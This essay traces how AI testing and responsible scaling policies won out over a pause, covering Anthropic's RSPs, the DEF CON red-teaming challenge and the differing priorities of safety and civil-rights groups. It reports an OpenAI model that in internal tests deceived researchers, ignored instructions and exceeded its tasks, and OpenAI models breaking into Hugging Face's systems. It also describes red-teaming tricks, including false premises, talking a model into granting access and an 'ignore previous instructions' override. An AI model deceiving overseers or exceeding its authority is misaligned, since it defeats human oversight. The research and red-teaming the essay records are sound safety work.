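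This still costs the companies little. They will pay for auditors and staff, but none of the four layers requires an auditor's approval before a release. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A penalty would most likely come under consumer protection law, which the FTC could try to use to treat a broken public promise as deception. To win such a case, the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that it had actually misled anyone. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting.

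## Why safety researchers accepted testing instead of a pause

Many safety researchers feared a catastrophe and would have accepted a far more expensive policy than testing, so its low price cannot explain why they supported it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, saw a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by AI with the wrong goals if companies built advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. In *We're not ready* (2023), he wrote that if it were all up to him, "the world would pause now". His pause would have been global and covered new chips and better algorithms as well as large training runs, and it might have lasted decades.

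Yet Karnofsky had spent the previous months encouraging companies to adopt responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which require a pause only if tests show a need for one. In an RSP, a company states which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, commits to testing its models for abilities beyond that level, and promises to pause if a model develops such abilities before better protections are ready. Much of the idea came from Paul Christiano of ARC, whose evaluation team is now METR.

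### Agreeing before the result is known

The case for these policies starts from disagreement over an immediate pause, which Karnofsky says three groups would refuse. The first finds the dangers far-fetched. The second thinks they are real but expects researchers to solve them in time, partly by studying stronger models. The third thinks the risks may be small and cares more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries.

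People who disagree about how dangerous the next model will be may still agree about what would alarm them. Suppose one person sees a 50% chance that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another sees a 1% chance. They will not agree to stop today, but both may accept that if a test shows this ability, the company should stop until it can prevent misuse and theft of the model. The sceptic can accept this condition because a halt seems unlikely, and the worried person can accept it because the company would halt in the cases that matter. They can therefore make the same promise now without first agreeing on how likely the danger is.

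METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) was openly aimed at both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. It also acknowledged that its argument works only if the tests are accurate enough. If a test misses a dangerous ability, development continues, and those who accepted testing instead of a moratorium have gained nothing. METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

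Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, and that the strictest conditions would affect only future models. He also thought open-source developers had less to fear from this approach, since it would never restrict language models that stayed below the thresholds. He asked supporters of a pause what would end it. If they had a condition in mind, they could ask companies and governments to write it into an RSP. Otherwise, he argued, they wanted a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for the time being.

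### The risk of a badly designed pause

Some of these researchers also feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a bad one. A government might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. Once the ban ended, companies could use these improvements all at once, and progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. AI development could also move to countries with looser rules.

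Karnofsky thought an American law against training runs above the current level would probably do good, even with weak enforcement at first, if the public broadly supported it and it lasted until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risks. He thought a pause by executive order would probably do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to repeal it. He had little confidence in either judgement, but his worry about repeal was reasonable, since Biden's successor later repealed his order on AI testing.

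Christiano (2023) reached a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He accepted that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs, but he thought it would be hard to achieve and very costly, and that RSPs could "get most of the benefit". He thought a very good RSP, well carried out, might cut the risk tenfold.

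One reader disputed that estimate in the discussion below Christiano's post, putting the likely reduction in risk first at about 1.15-fold and then at about 1.25-fold. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, Christiano's figure would bring it down to 2% and the reader's only to 16%. They disagreed mainly about how much a pause of several years and a vastly greater research effort would help. Christiano thought both would help a great deal, while the reader doubted that even then anyone could reliably tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Christiano also explained that his tenfold figure assumed international regulation, not just voluntary promises.

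None of the three men offered RSPs as a replacement for law. Christiano wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Karnofsky expected good rules to be hard to design, and wanted companies to make a first attempt that governments could learn from. In Hubinger's plan, companies would make promises and governments would then turn them into binding rules. Researchers would later learn to look inside a model and check its intentions, before models became able to seize power. Nobody could do this in 2023, so he wanted each policy to explicitly leave a place for the test, and companies to hold back the most dangerous models until someone developed it.

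### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely copied from the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, which meant early signs of dangerous abilities but no real risk of catastrophe. The commitments for level 3 had four parts:

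| Part | What Anthropic set for level 3 |
|---|---|
| Ability threshold | The model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself without help |
| Test | Evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective computing, and every three months; for self-copying, the line was 50% success on a list of tasks |
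| Required protection | Before training: security that makes theft by non-state attackers unlikely. Before release: expert red teamers try hard to get catastrophic help from the model, and fail |
| Response if protection is missing | Stop training and investigate; resume only with the protections in place, or after showing that the alarm was false |

Anthropic could not test a model at every moment of its training, so it designed its tests to give early warning. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute (roughly, the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method). If a model became dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, four times as much but still well short of 600. The margin helps only if the evaluators have guessed correctly where the danger begins.

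If a model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down access to the model's weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The promise to pause went much further than the White House commitments of two months earlier.

But Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. METR proposed a broader exception, under which a company that had tried everything else to stop dangerous rivals could continue if it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

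Christiano thought there was well over a 90% chance that the level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He still called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy.

### The policy in 2026

Anthropic later weakened the promise to stop. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 followed in early 2026, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the main change was that Anthropic no longer committed to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company had already released one (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

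The new policy relies more on disclosure. The April 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review, as well as an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

Karnofsky (2026), who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal of RSPs. He had hoped that company policies would become the minimum for regulation if political support for it proved strong, and if support proved weak, they might be the best available. Readers disputed this account, citing earlier descriptions of the commitments in which companies would delay development if necessary. The 2023 documents partly support both sides. Karnofsky had looked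 forward to regulation in his 2023 post, but Anthropic had plainly promised in its policy that it would itself stop.

RSPs achieved some of what their supporters wanted. Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's assessment that its RSP led it to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. California and New York then required such frameworks by law, though without the binding limits Hubinger had hoped for. A reader who returned to Hubinger's post in early 2025 concluded that RSPs might be "pauses done right" if international regulation enforced them, but not as voluntary promises.

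In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in a document from the day before, the company had judged its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The 2023 plan assumed that the first warning would come from a test result, but in this case it came from the company's forecast.

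In 2023, METR gave the ability to automate and quickly accelerate AI research as an example of a capability so dangerous that a policy might call for an indefinite pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks rather than stopping indefinitely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and would wait longer if necessary. Tests and thresholds may have made such a delay easier to justify, but the company decided how long the delay would be.

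### Researchers who asked for more than testing

Safety researchers who supported testing did not necessarily consider it enough. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked for much more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first released in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to hold developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models and to halt it in response to worrying abilities. In the meantime, they wanted companies to commit to specific safety measures to take if tests found specific dangers.

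This combination was possible because tests can trigger any of the stronger policies. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, proposes using them this way. Its *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* calls for a global "Pause Button" that governments would press when evaluations showed that models were becoming dangerous. PauseAI adds that blocking a release would not be enough, because a model could copy itself or build a stronger successor while still inside the laboratory.

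Supporters of RSPs disagreed about how prominently to say that a pause would be better. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader wanted every influential policymaker to know that many experts considered a well-made pause the ideal solution, because politicians might otherwise take "responsible scaling" to mean that it was safe to continue. Another replied that campaigns suffer when scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy just because it would work in theory. A third participant, who had helped with Anthropic's testing methods, thought that one company could defend continuing under a good plan, but that it was not sensible for the world as a whole to continue.

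### The burden of proof

The most serious objection from within the safety community is that testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If a company may proceed unless a test reveals a danger, the public and its testers have to show that the model is dangerous. Critics think the company should have to show that its model is safe, since many leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Evaluators cannot provide that proof, because they do not claim to certify any model as safe.

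The critics add that testing protects people only if a law forces companies to act on the results, and that almost no such laws exist. They also argue that testing uses money and talented people that could go toward campaigning for those laws.

Defenders of testing reply that some laws do exist, including the EU AI Act and state laws in California and New York. They also argue that testers did not create the present burden of proof. Where no law covers a product, a company may sell it, and the public has to persuade legislators to change that. American drug makers did not have to prove that new drugs were both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. On this view, legislators can more easily require tests if working tests and experienced testers already exist.

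The first reply is only partly convincing, because the European law is the only one of these that lets a regulator restrict or withdraw a model, and that power dates only from August 2026. The second reply is more convincing about how laws develop, but it does not show that this one will develop in time. Nobody has shown that testing diverted people and money from campaigning, or that more campaigning would have changed the outcome in Congress.

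Much of this dispute is about what happens when a test finds no problems. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to continue in that case. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues accepted that tests can easily miss problems, and they wanted developers to be required to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable. Governments could therefore use the same tests without putting the burden of proof on the public, provided that a clean result alone did not permit developers to go ahead.

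### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra contradicts some critics' stronger claim that no company has ever blocked, postponed or restricted a model before release because of testing. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but cancelled the launch in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) says *The New York Times* also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

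A narrower version of the claim still holds, because OpenAI's own tests led to the decision and no outside evaluator or law forced it. The reported problems were also about how the model tended to behave, whereas the RSPs of 2023 relied mainly on tests of what a model could do. The case shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of a bad result, but it is weak evidence that outsiders could make an unwilling company do the same. The American government did interrupt access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but they were already in use.

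Anthropic also made its own decision to hold models back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Proposals to pace AI development

Voluntary promises had not solved one of the pause letter's main concerns, that a company that stops alone falls behind. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter asking the US for help with this problem, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The list of signatories later grew to 1,171 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

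*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them. The letter asked the American government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances, but it did not call for an immediate pause. Like the RSPs, it could attract people who disagreed about whether to slow down now, because it asked only for the ability to do so. But the signatories wanted tools that would work across all the leading companies and countries, since each was under pressure not to slow down alone.

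Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in two essays. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- they would have to accept testing and audits
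- evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees
- a speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance
- government and industry would control the pace of the most advanced work, and the government could block risky training.

The last element would give tests the consequence they lacked in 2023. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But a government that can block a training run has much the same power as a licensing agency. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable even if they comply with the new law. The outline therefore combines testing with parts of all three policies that lost out to testing in 2023.

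The speed limit would require a company to wait after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has experimentally adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants Congress to impose.

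## How testing drew support from people worried about present harms and about catastrophe

The safety researchers who accepted testing instead of a pause mainly feared catastrophe. Other researchers and campaigners had worked for years on harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, wrongful arrests, loss of privacy and the spread of false information. In 2023 members of the two groups argued publicly about which dangers deserved attention, but many on both sides supported testing.

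### The dispute over which harms came first

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

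A month later *Nature* took the opposite view in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that such talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people AI affects today.

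Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editorial. Both have held senior posts at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species. In their view, *Nature* could not possibly have shown that the risk was that low. This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but it does not settle how much of a regulator's limited time the danger should take up, which was a large part of the critics' complaint.

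Some people tried to end the quarrel. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that the world also had to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that catastrophic risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms.

The dispute resurfaced before the Bletchley summit, when more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, they called the summit a closed-door event too focused on speculation about remote dangers. To them, the harms of AI meant "being fired from your job by algorithm"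 or being unfairly profiled for a loan. They criticised the summit's agenda and guest list but did not object to testing AI models.

### Agreeing on an act without agreeing on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of support an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without settling their deeper disagreements. Two judges might both rule that a city cannot ban a march, although one values free speech because it helps democracy and the other because it is a personal right. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein observes that people who disagree about an abstraction often move to something more particular. He regards such agreements as an important source of social stability.

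Two years before the disputes of 2023, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommended that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about catastrophe cooperate on policies they both supported. Stix and Maas thought this suited urgent practical problems that both groups shared, when their wider disagreement was unlikely to be resolved soon. One of their examples was disinformation. A person worried about the next election wants to limit it, and so does a person who fears that a society unable to agree on facts will handle much more powerful AI badly. They expected policymakers to listen more readily to a united community than to rival factions, and cited the scientists whose agreement on concrete goals helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

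In 2023, a civil rights group and a researcher who feared extinction could both support testing AI models without accepting each other's view of the future. The group could support it to expose discrimination, and the researcher could support it to detect a model that might help build a weapon.

But Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. They can also end a discussion too early, when more argument might have led both sides to prefer a different policy. And people may agree on a principle instead of a policy. Stix and Maas give the example of a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which is too vague to act on, unlike a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

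*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. The word "testing" falls somewhere between the two, because it describes an activity but leaves open what to test for. A good deal of the support for testing was agreement on a phrase, though it looked like agreement on a practice.

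### Two lists of harms under one word

People worried about present harms had their own tradition of testing. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, measured how often commercial programs misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Such tests compare how well a system treats different groups, so they need different experts, data and standards of success from dangerous capability evaluations.

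The two kinds of test can also take place in different settings. The Ada Lovelace Institute found two views of evaluation, a narrow one that covers only the model and its outputs, and a broader one that includes the effects on users and society once a product is in use. A laboratory can test whether a model can attack a network, but an evaluator has to look at a benefits office as well as the model to find out whether the office treats claimants unfairly.

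The official texts of 2023 mostly avoided choosing between the two lists:

| Text | Present harms | Catastrophic or security harms |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | Social harms such as bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying, control of physical systems |
| Executive Order 14110, definition of red teaming | "Harmful or discriminatory outputs" | Unforeseen behaviour and misuse, with no examples |
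| Executive Order 14110, definition of a dual-use model | None listed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; escape from human control |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November | "Societal risks", without examples | National security and public safety |

Biden's executive order on AI defined red teaming unusually broadly. *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, points out that security specialists normally use the term for simulated attacks, whereas the order included any structured search for flaws. The full text in the Federal Register calls for evaluations in both its safety and security principle and its civil rights principle, though the latter also asks for "rigorous regulation." The duty to report test results applied only to dual-use models, which the order defined entirely by a list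 of security dangers. So although the definition of testing covered discrimination, the reporting duty did little for people worried about it.

In the vaguer Bletchley statement, the UK government recorded that tests should cover capabilities that "may result in significant societal harms". A reader could take this to include biased lending decisions, or to mean only harms on the scale of mass disinformation.

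Vice President Kamala Harris tried to bring together concerns about present harms and catastrophe in a speech in London the day before that session. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) called AI-made biological weapons and huge cyberattacks profound threats. She also described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. She defined AI safety as dealing with "the full spectrum of AI risk" and announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. Its broad purpose gave nearly everyone a reason to welcome it, but she did not say how it should divide its staff between present harms and catastrophic risks.

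### The public red-teaming event at DEF CON

The largest joint exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers were AI Village, a community of security specialists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that works to widen access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, which assesses algorithms. The White House had announced the event in May and helped design it. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models.

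Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. Many were hackers, but the organisers also brought 220 students, and the group Black Tech Street brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. When participants thought they had made a model fail, they submitted the conversation for grading.

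The organisers based the tasks on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document about protecting the public from harmful automated systems. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, link 11 of the 21 tasks to its principle on algorithmic discrimination. No task asked for help with a biological weapon or tested whether a model could copy itself. In the task closest to hacking, the model played a company's system administrator, and the participant had to persuade it to grant special access. This tested whether someone could fool the model, not whether the model could break into a network.

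ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates for some of the tasks, and the slides show how many conversations each one attracted:

| What the participant had to make the model do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
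| Misstate or invent an American law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrect, treating a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Say that some group of people is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The models were much easier to lead into mistakes than into open bigotry. Asking a question with a false premise worked well. One participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the model wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts.

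The graders accepted 2,702 conversations, a success rate of 15.5% if one counts all 17,469 conversations, as Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) does, or 42% if one counts only the 6,384 that participants submitted. Neither rate is much use for judging a particular company's model. According to the organisers' report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the vendors, some of which had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

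The event worked better as politics. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House that it had shown the value of outside red teaming for safety and security and also for "bias, discrimination, and privacy". ITPro Today quotes two supporters who drew different lessons. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence suggested that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about how chatbots confirm people's existing biases. Cem Anil of Anthropic said that models could not yet cause catastrophic harm but might in future, and that events like this one helped researchers prepare. They supported the same event for different reasons, which makes it a clear example of an incompletely theorised agreement.

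### The American consultation on AI accountability

A government consultation provides broader but less precise evidence. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. The question covered all kinds of AI, including software that sorts job applications. The agency received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023).

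Anthropic asked the government to fund better evaluations and to require outside red teaming before a model's release. NTIA's summary, *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), reports a fair amount of support "among stakeholders from different constituencies" for opening AI systems to more scrutiny. Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) lists other points many commenters agreed on, including oversight designed for each sector and money to develop the field of AI accountability.

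The comments NTIA received are evidence of a broad coalition, but weaker evidence than their number suggests. NTIA describes the shared views as "significant plurality (if not majority) sentiments", so fewer than half of the commenters may have held some of them. People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the public. Some commenters who wanted more scrutiny may also have meant published documents or access for researchers rather than audits.

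NTIA later called for independent audits, and the objections had little to do with which harms matter most. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that American businesses should be hiring AI developers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt faster. Like the companies in the GovAI survey, she was more comfortable with good practice than with government involvement.

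### Critics who wanted more than audits

Some of the strongest doubts came from people who worked on present harms and knew audits well. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute argued that policy on algorithms should move beyond audits. It warned that audits could strengthen the technology industry, since companies control the access that auditors need and can help decide what counts as a good result. An audit also tends to assume that the product should exist. If it finds that a face recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups, the company may fix this, but the fix won't help people who object to constant surveillance. AI Now preferred firm legal limits on companies and wanted to require them to show that they were not causing harm.

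AI Now thus objected to testing on much the same grounds as the safety researchers who complained that it puts the burden of proof on the public. The two groups disagreed about which harms were most serious, but the critics of testing in both wanted a similar change in the law, so a coalition for stricter rules was possible in principle. Testing may have made one less likely by giving both groups something easier to support, which is the danger Stix and Maas had in mind when they warned against agreeing too early. Nobody can show that this happened, and the groups' distrust of each other in 2023 would have been an obstacle anyway.

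In a policy brief that October, Data & Society, a research institute in New York, argued more narrowly that red teaming worked best where people already agreed on what counts as a failure, and that it could not replace impact assessments, audits and consultation with the people affected. In the DEF CON tasks, for example, everyone could see that a model had failed if it revealed a hidden credit card number. But whether a sentence about an ethnic group is a harmful stereotype may depend on who is asking and why, and the organisers' own report acknowledged that context makes bias hard to define. Data & Society did not reject red teaming, and in 2025 it published *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

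The people most exposed to present harms also had little influence over the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that affected communities were rarely involved in designing evaluations, which seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest. It suggested that governments could require more public participation. DEF CON had shown one way to involve the public, but the next year's event had a different purpose. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as a "less flashy and more procedural" attempt to simulate a realistic evaluation of a language model.

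### How long the shared support lasted

At first UK AISI studied both kinds of harm. In early 2024 it described a test of whether a model gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' wealth. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images.

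The government stopped focusing on discrimination but kept the harms that police and security services deal with, including present ones such as fraud and child abuse. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 still covered some social questions, namely political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, as well as hacking and biology.

The change in the United States was sharper. Under Biden, discriminatory outputs had been an official example of what red teams should look for. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute in June 2025, it directed the new centre towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That December President Trump signed an order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination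 on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results.

American government testing in 2026 reflects these priorities. NIST has described work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. NIST's testers found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable than leading American ones, and sometimes tricked the DeepSeek models into sending phishing emails or stealing login details. In his order of June 2026, Trump asked only for a measure of hacking ability. Hacking was no longer a distant danger by then. The following month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The division between present and future harms had become less useful, but that did little for the people who had campaigned about discrimination.

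The agreement proved as brittle as Stix and Maas had feared. It had never included a promise to keep testing for any particular harm, so a new government could drop half of the list and still say that it supported testing. Few people opposed testing in 2023 partly because "testing" could mean so many things, but that breadth left the weaker partners in the coalition with no protection once governments had to decide what their testers should work on.

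The dispute continues among people who do red teaming. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* accepts that keeping dangerous abilities from determined attackers is important, but argues that worst-case scenarios should not consistently overshadow "the very real harms already occurring".

Singapore's government has continued to include bias in its AI testing. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, worked with Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers at DEF CON, on a similar exercise for Asia. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA (2026) has since reported on a second multilingual and multicultural challenge.

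## Why testing suited governments with few technical staff

In June 2023 only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants in the British department responsible for AI was a frontier AI researcher. A government with so few researchers would struggle to license models, but it could start testing them.

A government can run a testing body with fewer specialists than a licensing office would need. A licensing office has to define what counts as safe before it can decide its first application. It also has to decide every application, give reasons for any refusal and defend the refusal if the company appeals. Suppose that judging one model takes five specialists two months, and that companies apply for 20 licences a year. The office would need about 17 specialists to keep up, and any shortage would delay companies' product releases. A testing body with five specialists could choose six models a year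 and leave the rest untested. It could also improve its methods as it went, without having to decide how safe a model must be.

A testing body is also quicker to set up. Licensing needs a new law, whereas a minister can hire researchers into an existing department.

### The proposals of 2021 and 2023

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) urged governments to measure AI routinely, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought governments relied too much on calling in experts now and then, which was slow and left officials unprepared for technologies such as face recognition and deepfakes.

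They wanted governments to test AI products already in use, track which areas of research were advancing fastest, and follow abilities that mattered for security, such as attacking other software without human help. Universities or companies could do some of this work, but they wanted government to set the aims and keep the core in-house, so that officials would gain technical skills and depend less on outsiders. Their model was NIST, the American standards agency, which in 2019 had tested more than a hundred face recognition systems for differences between demographic groups.

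Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a need that some part of government already had. For example, they suggested a competition to find weaknesses in widely used image recognition systems. A pilot would train staff and help win funding for something larger. It would also guard against what they saw as the most natural way for a measurement body to fail, which was that its findings would never reach the officials who make decisions.

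They expected measurement to help governments regulate faster, not to replace regulation. They also expected it to give governments gentler tools, such as public rankings of products. Without it, they predicted, AI would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also predicted that companies would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial interests. That prediction was partly right, since companies designed many of the tests that governments later relied on.

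In April 2023, four weeks after the date on the pause letter, Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* made much the same argument about NIST. Anthropic saw merit in the calls for new agencies and for a pause, but proposed that Congress take a simpler, "shovel ready" step and give NIST more money to measure AI. It called measurement a "prerequisite to effective regulation".

Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) asked for only $15 million more than the year before and 22 more posts. These figures included the $5 million and roughly 11 posts that NIST had already requested. The new posts would have doubled NIST's AI staff, so the agency had only about 22 people working on AI. Congress had last met NIST's AI staffing request in full in the 2020 budget. With the extra money, NIST could build a voluntary testing service where developers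 would check language models before release, much as makers of face recognition systems already submitted theirs for testing.

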